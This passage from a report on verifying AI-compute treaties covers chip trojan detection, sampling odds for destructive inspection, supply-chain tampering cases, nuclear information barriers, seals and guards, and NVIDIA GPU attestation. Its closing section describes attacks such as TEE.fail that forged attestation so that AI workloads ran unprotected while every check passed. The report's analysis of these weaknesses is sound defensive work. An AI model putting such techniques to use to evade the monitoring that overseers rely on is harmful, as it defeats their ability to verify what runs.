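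| Synchrotron X-rays | About 19 nm | Days for a very small area | Only in thinned form |
| Delayering and electron microscopy | A few nm | About 37 hours per mm² at 28 nm, for one layer | No |

### Nothing agreed to compare with

Puschner and colleagues could find the changes because they had the design files. FPGA vendors treat their chip layouts as trade secrets, so inspectors who photographed an FPGA would have no file to compare the pictures with. If a vendor did release a file, inspectors would have to consider whether the file itself contained a trojan. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* assumes an honest designer, and so do Dorschel and colleagues.

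In the steps Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would check that the chip matches the claimed layout, that the layout matches the claimed circuit, and, if they distrust the designer, that the circuit contains no backdoor. Baker and colleagues say that automatically comparing a scanned layout with the hardware's source code still needs research. Inspectors could also try to reproduce the layout by rerunning the design software, but a single large modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not give the same result twice.

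A known clean chip can replace the design file in some of the methods above, but somebody has to establish that it is clean. Grouping programs like the one used by Ashok and colleagues don't need a clean chip because they look for differences between chips in a batch, so they can't detect a trojan that every chip in the batch shares.

An FPGA's regular grid helps inspectors because they could compare each block with thousands of supposedly identical neighbours, much as Dorschel and colleagues built a model of each cell type from 50 examples. A trojan in a few blocks should stand out even without the vendor's file. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues pointed out that the same regularity also helps attackers. The comparison would miss a change that the vendor or the foundry made identically to every block. It also wouldn't help inspectors check the configuration controller, the part they would most like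 to check, which may appear only once on the chip.

The comparison also has to convince people who did not carry it out. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a blog post by the blockchain infrastructure company Flashbots, raises the questions of what kind of blueprint anyone can use to cross-check a chip and why a user should trust a third party's analysis. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on the company's forum, describes secretly adding deliberately altered chips to the samples to catch inspectors who don't actually examine them. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, which could open a new route for attacks. The proposal does not settle what should happen when an inspector reports a trojan in a chip that nobody altered on purpose.

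This last case matters most in a treaty. A verifier could announce a trojan that doesn't exist to force a change of supplier, and a prover could dismiss a real finding as dust. The inspection will already have destroyed the chip. The forum discussion suggests analysing chips in public, like a vote recount. Rivals could at least have both teams present throughout and divide the samples, so that a real trojan in the masks would appear in both laboratories' samples.

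### Destroyed samples and installed chips

An inspector who has dissolved a chip can no longer install it. Suppose the parties buy 100 monitors and one of them contains a trojan. If they choose 10 at random and take them apart, the chance that the bad one is among them is

$$\frac{10}{100} = 10\%,$$

even if the laboratory never overlooks anything. To reach 95%, they would have to destroy 95 of the 100. The arithmetic is the same as for random audits of hashes, but a prover with one falsified record in a hundred has many thousands of chances to be caught, and here there are only 100 chips.

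Sampling does much better against tampering on a larger scale. If 10 of the 100 monitors are bad, destroying 10 finds at least one with a probability of

$$1 - \frac{90}{100} \times \frac{89}{99} \times \cdots \times \frac{81}{91} \approx 67\%.$$

If all 100 are bad, destroying one chip is enough. This case is realistic because a foundry prints chips with a set of *masks*, stencils that carry the pattern for each layer, and a trojan in the masks reaches every chip printed with them. But Ashok and colleagues warn that a foundry could pay for a second set of masks and use it for only part of a batch. A state trying to subvert a treaty would probably accept that cost. Inspectors should therefore worry about the case behind the 10% figure, which applies only if nobody swaps the chips on their way to the data centre.

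Ashok and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of inspection. Inspectors would measure every chip without damaging it, sort the chips into groups that behave alike, and dissect one from each group. If a dissected chip had a trojan, they would reject its whole group. This would close most of the gap if the groups separated good chips from bad. However, a trojan of a few cells is far too small for the magnetic images to detect, so a tampered chip would be grouped with clean ones.

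Buying more chips than necessary also helps. If the parties buy 1,000 FPGAs, one of them bad, and choose 100 at random for installation, the bad one has only a 10% chance of going into service. They could dissect some of the other 900 immediately and store the rest as evidence for later, when microscopes may be better. At Cankaya's estimated price of $5,000 each, the 900 spares would cost $4.5 million, while a site with 200,000 GPUs costs billions. Microscope time is a tighter constraint than money, since photographing the lowest layer of 100 chips at five months each would take one microscope more than 40 years.

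### Assurance in tiers

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats to a chip from design through manufacturing and the available countermeasures. It concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection and argues for several overlapping defences, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. A monitor would need the strictest defences, and a site needs so few monitors at its edge that the parties could spend far more on each one than a commercial buyer would.

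Dorschel and colleagues rank the measures by cost, which would fit such tiers. They would start with signed design files, strict access controls and a record of every change, then exclude the look-alike cells, then run routine electrical and power tests. Next would come electron microscopy, where the required assurance justifies the expense, and finally doping-sensitive imaging. Only the chip's designer can take the first two steps, so they favour a custom chip over an FPGA from a vendor's catalogue.

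To overcome the chip industry's secrecy, Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral third-party authorities and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. An FPGA vendor would have to show the authority the chip's complete layout. Neither rival could check the chip against that layout, so both would have to accept the authority's findings.

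## Tampering in the supply chain and what arms inspectors did about it

A chip that leaves the foundry exactly as its vendor designed it can still be tampered with before it reaches the customer. Packaging firms seal the bare silicon, or *die*, into its housing, assemblers solder the finished chips to circuit boards, and distributors ship the boards to customers. Someone at any of these steps could swap a die, add a component to a board or load different firmware. Cankaya and colleagues count die swapping among the attacks that no update can repair once the device is in service.

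This kind of tampering requires no access to a foundry. It is also easy to target, because anyone who intercepts a parcel can read the address on it, whereas a foundry has to guess which of its blank FPGAs will end up in a sensitive system. But a component added to a circuit board is far larger than a trojan inside a chip, so inspectors with a trusted sample have a much better chance of spotting it.

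### What the known cases prove

In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden in the book *No Place to Hide*. In a 2010 internal newsletter, an NSA manager explained that the agency intercepted routers and servers on their way to its targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants that would report back to the agency, and repackaged the devices for delivery. Photographs show staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later shipped some sensitive orders to unrelated addresses to hide who the customer was.

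These documents are strong evidence because the NSA was describing its own work to its own staff. They don't show whether the implants were extra components or altered firmware, and nothing in them suggests that the agency changed any silicon. A treaty's inspectors could counter this attack by ordering more devices than they need and deciding only after delivery which ones to install.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, largely from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. It sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to others. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Nobody had to intercept a shipment because the weakness was built into the product, so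 customers could not have found it by comparing two machines of the same model.

Crypto AG also weakens the case for buying a monitor's chips from a neutral country, since customers chose the company partly because it was Swiss. The Soviet Union and China distrusted its links to the West, so they never bought its machines. But if a party to a treaty refused to buy the monitor's chips, there would be no monitor.

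In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded across Lebanon and Syria, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. Israel had arranged the production of the pagers and hidden a small explosive charge in each battery pack. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm, and the attackers had created web pages and online shops so that the unfamiliar battery would look like an established product if buyers checked its history. A forged paper trail could also mislead inspectors who rely on documents to establish a chip's age or origin.

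The most famous story about tampered circuit boards has the least evidence behind it. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story relied on 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no tampering. Bloomberg stood by the story and added to it in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced a tampered board or one of the chips.

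The attack is feasible. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a two-dollar chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and gained administrator access, using tools that cost less than $200. Like the NSA's staff, Elkins needed physical access to the device. But his demonstration does not show that anyone did this to Supermicro, and a treaty body would have trouble acting on a story like Bloomberg's. The parties would need to agree beforehand that any accusation must come with a physical device that both sides can examine.

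### The same problem with nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have worked on two-sided trust for much longer than AI researchers. To confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, inspectors have to measure the warheads, but the measurements could reveal how to build one. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British work for the Ministry of Defence, describes a 1967 American field test in which inspectors had to tell 40 real weapons from 32 fakes. They were right less than half the time with the least access and about 80% of the time with the most. The size of the team made little difference.

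The same test included 80 attempts to cheat on the measurements of the plutonium and uranium that came out of the weapons. Inspectors caught at most three. The final report still called a 4% chance of exposure a substantial risk for the cheater, though a covert adversary with a great deal to gain might disagree.

To deal with the conflict between access and secrecy, engineers developed the *information barrier*, a sealed system that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it and displays only a simple result such as pass or fail. As with an AI monitor, the inspector has to check that the device is not rigged (authentication), and the host has to check that it leaks no secrets (certification).

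The British programme assumed that the host would supply all the equipment, because anything near explosives and nuclear material has to meet the host's safety rules. Alexander Glaser of Princeton, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), points out that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light". This is less of a problem in a data centre, where an explosion is unlikely and the verifier could supply its own equipment.

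Information barriers work in one of two ways. An *attribute* system checks whether an object has agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A *template* system compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Templates are harder to fool, but the recording contains secrets, so the parties have to store it where neither can reach it alone.

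The most ambitious project was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1996 to verify plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Its experts chose three attributes to check: plutonium is present, there is at most one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, and the mass exceeds an agreed minimum. After nearly 200 meetings, the governments ended the initiative in 2002 and called it a success. Russian scientists later finished the measuring device with support from American laboratories. Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that it was demonstrated to an American and Russian audience at Sarov in June 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium.

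The United Kingdom and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They published the hardware schematics and software and practised on a mock bomb containing ordinary radioactive sources. In 2011, China's weapons laboratory completed its own system, which checks six plutonium attributes.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) compares the electronics in these devices. Simplicity was a stated goal of nearly all the projects, but few achieved it.

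| System | Builder | Electronics | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven, US | Intel 186 processor and an FPGA | Field trials on warheads and components |
| TRIS | Sandia, US | 586 processor running DOS | Told weapon types apart at the Pantex weapons plant |
| AMS/IB | Several US laboratories | Five computers running DOS and Windows | Demonstration for Russian officials in 2000 |
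| NG-AMS | US laboratories | PC running Windows XP, with a simple 8-bit chip as the barrier | Working system, 2005–2008 |
| UK–Norway | Joint team | Modern 8-bit microcontroller | Two prototypes |
| IBX | Princeton | Red Pitaya board with an FPGA and a processor | Prototype in 2015 |
| IBX II | Princeton | 6502 processor from the 1970s | Prototype in 2019 |

The IBX is the most similar of these to the monitors proposed for AI. Princeton's team chose the Red Pitaya, an inexpensive measuring board, because its FPGA can process detector signals very quickly with few other parts. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) presents the board as evidence that common computing platforms might be suitable for inspections. The circuit modules and software are open source, but the board's circuit diagram, the processor and the bitstream are proprietary. The board's chip is a Zynq-7010, from the family on which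 researchers later demonstrated the unfixable attack on Xilinx's 7-Series. By 2019, members of the same team had switched to a chip from the 1970s.

### A processor older than the problem

The IBX II runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, whereas current processors have billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a large working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody in the 1970s could have planted a backdoor against an inspection device that did not exist yet. The chip's features are also several micrometres across, so inspectors could examine them with methods far too coarse for a modern FPGA.

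The device counts gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 broad groups. It then calculates how far the counts are from the template:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the measured count in group $i$ and $T_i$ is the template's count. A large total means the objects differ. In 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, the totals for the two sets of measurements were clearly separate. Each measurement takes two to three minutes. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a patient reviewer to read in full.

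The prototype isn't entirely vintage. It uses a commercial module for its high-voltage supply and a separate chip to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. Factories still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to establish that a given chip is old. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine the chips with X-ray microscopes or confirm their age directly.

A 6502 is too slow to hash the traffic on a fast network link. Even if it could handle one byte in every tick of its one-megahertz clock, it would process 8 million bits a second, and a 400 Gb/s link carries 50,000 times as much. Installing only FPGAs made before the monitor was designed would give a weaker form of the same protection, because an FPGA has far more room for a trojan than a 6502, and its vendor would have known that some customers use FPGAs for security.

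### Measuring without a computer

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) removed the computer altogether. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* describes a barrier built from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to test on a bench or cut open. The device fires neutrons at an object and counts those that arrive within a chosen span of a few millionths of a second, when uranium-235 would absorb them. A row of lights displays the count. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal, so the host can concentrate on checking those.

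In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake, with odds of about one in a billion that the difference was due to chance. That figure comes from the two days when the neutron source was stable. The team did not test fakes with a misleading shape, and it left the detector, its power supply and the cables for others to authenticate. The team acknowledges that someone could still substitute a bad component during manufacture or shipping.

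Other methods keep the secret out of the instrument. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a way to encrypt the measurement physically. The host places a foil of undisclosed composition in the neutron beam for both the reference warhead and the candidate. The inspector can compare the two results but can't tell how much of each comes from the foil. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar physical hash that doesn't rely on electronics or software.

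The *zero-knowledge* method, which Glaser and two colleagues published in 2014, lets the inspector learn whether a warhead is genuine and nothing else about it. Suppose 300 neutrons would reach a detector behind a thick part of a genuine warhead and 700 would reach one behind a thin part. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300. If the warhead is genuine, both detectors end at 1,000, apart from random variation, and the inspector sees a flat result with no image of the weapon. If the host has changed the warhead, the totals are uneven.

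A dishonest host could load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To guard against this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector randomly decides which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the candidate. A set loaded for the fake then has a 50% chance of being used on the genuine warhead and exposing the host. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the comparison on test objects with non-electronic detectors.

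A panel at Sandia National Laboratories thought that the analogy with cryptography "breaks down quickly". Repeating a neutron measurement takes time and money, whereas a calculation can be repeated with almost no time or money. The method also shows only that two objects match, so the parties need another way to establish that the reference warhead is real. Inspectors could pick one at random from a deployed missile.

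AI monitors can use only part of this approach. A glass splitter copies light without computing anything, much as a foil filters neutrons. But hashing needs a lot of logic. SHA-3 has to store 1,600 bits while it runs, more than the 500 parts of the analogue barrier could hold.

### Letting the other side choose

Random choice also helps authenticate the equipment. The supplier delivers several identical devices, and the other side picks one to use and another to take home and dissect. The device taken home has never measured anything secret, so the host can let it leave.

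Suppose a prover supplies ten monitors and has rigged five. The chance that inspectors install a rigged one and take home a clean one is

$$\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} \approx 28\%.$$

The prover can't improve on this by rigging more or fewer monitors, and the laboratory has a 50% chance of receiving a rigged one, which is a poor prospect for a covert adversary. If the inspectors take home all nine other monitors, the prover can rig only one safely, and that one has a 10% chance of going into service.

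Kowitt and colleagues describe a version for equipment that the inspectors supply, which they take from Engel and Danagoulian. The host destroys and examines all but two of $n$ copies, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the risk of an undetected malicious device at

$$p = \frac{2}{n(n-1)},$$

which is about 2% for ten copies. This is the chance that two rigged copies turn out to be the two survivors. A single rigged copy would survive with probability $2/n$, or 20%. The lower figure therefore holds only if cheating requires both devices, for example because each checks the other. One device that leaks a prover's model weights would be enough to do the damage.

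All these figures assume that the laboratory recognises a rigged device when it dissects one. That is reasonable for 500 resistors and transistors, but much less certain for an FPGA, which could take months to photograph. Choosing devices at random still works well against someone who tampers with the circuit board or the bitstream of a few devices, since those changes are easier to find.

American engineers used random selection for the NG-AMS in the table above. They also bought its commercial parts blind, which makes it harder for a supplier to prepare a special batch. Both steps help against interception, but neither would have exposed a company like Crypto AG.

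### Seals, tags and guards

Once the parties have chosen a device, they need to know that nobody opens it. In the British dismantling procedures, inspectors may enter the room only before and after the work, and the room has few entrances, each with its own checks. Dismantling can take months and storage can last years, so inspectors can't watch every container. They put a seal on each one to show whether anyone has opened it.

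Ordinary seals are an unreliable way to detect tampering. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (Johnston and Warner, 2020) draws on the work of a team at Argonne National Laboratory whose job was to defeat seals. The assessment dates from about 2010. The team had studied hundreds of seals and many programmes that used them, and concluded that most of these programmes were largely for show. The seals were easy to defeat without leaving evidence, the rules for using them were inadequate, and the people who installed and inspected them rarely had the training to recognise tampering. According to Johnston and Warner, a device that relies mainly on a sticky label or a mechanical switch is about as secure as one with no tamper detection.

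They also list 25 warning signs of security that exists mostly for show, such as great urgency, confident promoters and the absence of reviewers with a hacker's mentality. In their judgment, 64% of the signs usually apply to nuclear seal programmes, 68% to information barriers and only 24% to the *two-person rule*, which requires at least two people to be present for any critical activity. They admit that these scores are opinions, and the scores give every sign the same weight. But their main explanation, that engineers tend to guard against accidents rather than intelligent opponents, is convincing.

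Several of the signs fit AI monitors. Their advocates feel great urgency, and much of the published work focuses more on digital attacks than on physical parts such as the box, its screws and its power supply. But outside attackers are starting to test some of the hardware. Lucid Computing's testbed, where a red team controls the test plan, follows Johnston and Warner's advice to look for weaknesses early and repeatedly.

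Better seals are possible, as Johnston and Warner say. Sandia's engineers developed a tag made of reflective particles scattered at random in a transparent layer. Nobody can reproduce the pattern, so inspectors can recognise the original from a photograph taken during installation. Opening a weld or joint disturbs a tag applied across it. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) built a sensor that likewise cannot be reproduced. Inspectors can test how it responds to chosen inputs and confirm that nobody has replaced it, without trusting any electronics or secret key.

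A tag like this would suit an AI monitor's case, and both sides can keep a photograph of the tag. It would protect only the joints it covers. Inspectors would also have to bring a camera they trust into the prover's building, and the prover may want to inspect the camera.

Guards are probably more practical for data centres than for warhead storage. The monitors at the building's edge could sit in one or two rooms, where guards from both sides could watch them around the clock. Filling one post continuously takes about five people, so each side would need about five guards per room, which is affordable for a site that costs billions. But guards can be bribed or distracted, and Johnston and Warner found that organisations apply even the two-person rule inconsistently.

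### Did the arms inspectors fail?

In a blog post, Cankaya argues that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides could trust. According to an unnamed review quoted in the post, there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Kütt and Glaser, who have built such devices, broadly agree. They wrote in 2019 that no viable system had emerged after almost thirty years, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics. They consider a system viable only if the host does not object to its measuring secret objects and the inspector has high confidence in the result, which may require taking the device apart afterwards.

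Saying that information barriers "failed" leaves out how little demand there was for them. No treaty has ever required one. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, counted deployed warheads but did not verify their dismantlement, and it expired in February 2026. Vavrek and colleagues note that its authentication procedures were limited because its measurements were limited. The storage site in Russia that prompted much of the attribute work took only plutonium already converted to unclassified shapes, so nobody needed the barriers there. Yan and Glaser report that most development slowed after the late 1990s. The devices worked as intended in demonstrations, but governments never had to decide whether to rely on them.

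How much secrecy to require was also partly a choice. Britain's programme assumed that inspectors must learn nothing about a weapon's design. In 1989, by contrast, Soviet officials let American scientists hold a detector about 70 centimetres from a warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea for about 20 minutes and keep the full readings, which apparently gave away no sensitive design information.

Nobody has persuaded two rivals to rely on the same complex chip, and the people who tried hardest moved towards simpler hardware. I think it is too strong to predict from this that nobody will. The record counts against an FPGA monitor that both sides have to take on trust, but it is weaker evidence about whether rivals would accept an imperfect device if they badly wanted an agreement. An AI monitor also has an advantage over an information barrier, because it outputs a list of hashes that the prover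 can recompute and the verifier can later check against the originals, while an inspector who sees a green light on an information barrier has nothing to check it against.

### Evidence of tampering instead of immunity

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that it shows afterwards that it was attacked, rather than tamper-proof, meaning that it withstands every attack. Ansari's model is the IAEA, whose inspectors rely on being able to detect violations rather than on making them physically impossible. Ansari distinguishes between companies, non-state groups and governments as opponents, and no monitor in a government's own building can be expected to resist every attack by that government.

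Using a sealed box outside the AI chips also avoids the wait for new chips. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature. Built-in metering of a chip's computations, for instance, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

The standard suits a covert adversary, who wants to avoid being caught. But the parties must agree on what a broken seal means, because the prover may blame a cleaner or a clumsy technician. If inspectors visit every 30 days and find damage, they can't tell which hashes since their last visit are genuine, so up to 30 days of records are in doubt. More frequent visits shorten that period. Continuous video from cameras on both sides might date the damage to the minute, but the cameras need protection too.

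A workable rule might treat any period with a broken seal as unmonitored, whatever the cause, and require the prover to account for it in some other way. This would give the prover a strong reason to keep its own staff away from the monitor. But one of the verifier's inspectors could damage a seal and blame the prover, so the two-person rule would have to apply to every visit.

Tamper-evident seals protect the prover less than the verifier. If the verifier supplies a monitor that leaks, an intact seal shows only that nobody has altered the monitor since it was sealed. The makers of the rigged pagers and encryption machines had finished their work long before delivery, so a seal applied at delivery would not have revealed it.

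## GPU trusted execution environments compared with an external monitor

Nobody has finished building an external monitor, and both sides would have to inspect, install and guard it. Leading AI chips, by contrast, already contain circuits that produce signed evidence about their own state. NVIDIA calls its version *confidential computing* and first offered it on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. This feature can provide evidence that a device outside the chip cannot, but anyone who relies on it must trust NVIDIA and the maker of the server's main processor.

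### How attestation works on an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the rest by studying the company's patents and open-source drivers and by intercepting messages between the software and an H100.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the *device identity key*, into fuses on each GPU, where only one of the chip's internal security processors can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

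When the GPU starts, code in its read-only memory checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. The chip then mixes its fused secret with hashes of that firmware to derive a second key, the *attestation key*, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Software acting for the verifier can then check the GPU in four steps:

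1. It collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks each signature. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
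4. It downloads the correct hashes from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report.

NVIDIA therefore supplies the chip, the keys, the list of revoked certificates and the answers that the report has to match.

To provide this protection, the GPU needs a *protected virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, derive session keys from it (44 on an H100), and use those keys to protect what they send each other. The GPU also blocks the rest of the server from reading its protected memory. The data in that memory is unencrypted because the GPU has to compute with it.

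The virtual machine has its own attestation report, which relies on keys from Intel or AMD and includes a hash of the software loaded at the start. A verifier needs this report as well as the GPU's, because the virtual machine controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

Most of the firmware is closed, and an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents differ on which of the H100's security processors performs attestation. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 of about four million control addresses still returned values to the rest of the server, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do. The researchers found that the system encrypts the content of commands to the GPU but not all the accompanying bookkeeping data, so an operator could follow the activity and perhaps interfere with the order of commands.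 They could not assess one of the six data paths because NVIDIA keeps its software secret. The problems they reported to NVIDIA concern leaks and interference with data in transit, not forged attestation reports.

### Everyone a verifier has to trust

In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) of the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai list what users of AMD's technology have to take on trust. Adding the GPU makes the list longer:

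- NVIDIA must have designed the GPU without a backdoor, kept its signing keys secret, certified only genuine GPUs and published correct reference hashes.
- Intel or AMD must have done the same for the main processor, and its security firmware must have no exploitable flaws.
- The foundries must have made both chips as designed. TSMC makes NVIDIA's GPUs and AMD's server processors.
- The suppliers of smaller parts must be honest too. On some boards, a controller from Microchip checks the first firmware the GPU loads.
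- Whoever houses the server must not attack its hardware physically.
- The software inside the virtual machine must be sound, because attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe.

Asad and colleagues write that a system like AMD's "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". That is a good trade for a bank that rents servers, since AMD has little reason to sabotage its own product to read one customer's files. Rival states face a greater risk, because a government could order a vendor to help it.

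The vendor, or anyone else who controls NVIDIA's root signing key, could fake reports without altering a chip. They could certify a key stored on an ordinary computer, which could then sign reports for a GPU that does not exist. Inspecting real GPUs would not reveal this fraud, whereas a hardware trojan leaves physical evidence in the chip.

Relying on the chipmaker's certificates can also require more trust from one side than the other. An American inspector at a Chinese site full of NVIDIA chips would probably accept NVIDIA's certificates, while a Chinese inspector in Texas would have to trust an American company's statements about its American customers. If the Chinese site used Huawei's chips, the American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the companies that have built or announced a version of confidential computing.

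### The backdoor dispute

China has already publicly questioned NVIDIA's good faith. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence, but referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and to unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

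NVIDIA denied the allegation at once. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers and hostile states.

Nobody has published evidence against the denial, but outsiders can't confirm it either. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. At the speed of the inspection at 28 nanometres described earlier, photographing only its lowest layer would take one microscope

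$$37.4 \times 814 \approx 30{,}400 \text{ hours,}$$

or about three and a half years, and the H100's features are much finer than that study could reliably check. NVIDIA would also have to release the chip's layout.

A prover whose data centre runs on NVIDIA chips is already exposed to any risk they carry, so also using them for attestation would add little risk. The verifier would take on a new risk, because its judgment of compliance would depend on NVIDIA's honesty.

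American legislation may deepen Chinese suspicion. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, calls location checks a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the act in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sold abroad. The mechanism would have to help show whether anyone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

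The bill defines the term broadly enough to cover software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Commerce could comply without asking for any new circuit. A stricter option would have the GPU respond to signals in a way that reveals roughly where it is. The industry's public and private statements differ on whether this is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives told him they could implement the measures, though they put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

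The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the group has three bills, including the Chip Security Act, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Another of the bills would stop sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. None was law as of 4 December. By then, NVIDIA had announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

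The Chinese regulator cited proposals to require location checks when it summoned NVIDIA, although such a check neither reads a customer's data nor switches off the chip, and so is not a backdoor in the usual sense. A law requiring the checks would show that Washington can dictate what goes into NVIDIA's products, and a Chinese inspector could reasonably wonder what else Washington might ask for in secret. If Congress also blocks Blackwell exports, more of China's AI work will probably run on Chinese chips, and NVIDIA's keys will be useless for checking that work.

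### What researchers have broken

Three attacks published in 2025 reached secrets in the main processor's protected memory by tampering with the server's memory hardware. A fourth, published in 2026, used only software. All four targeted the processor that hosts the protected virtual machine or an older related processor, and none extracted a key from a GPU.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Cost of equipment | Processors affected | Result |
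|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the server | About $50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Broke Intel's memory protection and undermined AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with newer DDR5 memory | Extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine |
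| Attack on EPYC Milan (2026) | Control of the server's software and firmware | No special equipment | AMD's third-generation EPYC | Extracted the root secret behind AMD's attestation |

Earlier research put the cost of equipment for this type of physical attack at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and they argue that hobbyists could do the same. With the key they extracted, they could sign false reports for any machine, including one without any protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran AI work outside the protected environment while every check still passed.

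That last result matters most for a treaty. NVIDIA's report was genuine, and the GPU that signed it was presumably working correctly. The forged part was the link between the GPU and the machine supposedly using it, and that link depends on the main processor's attestation. A prover with the same ability could present reports from one machine as evidence about another.

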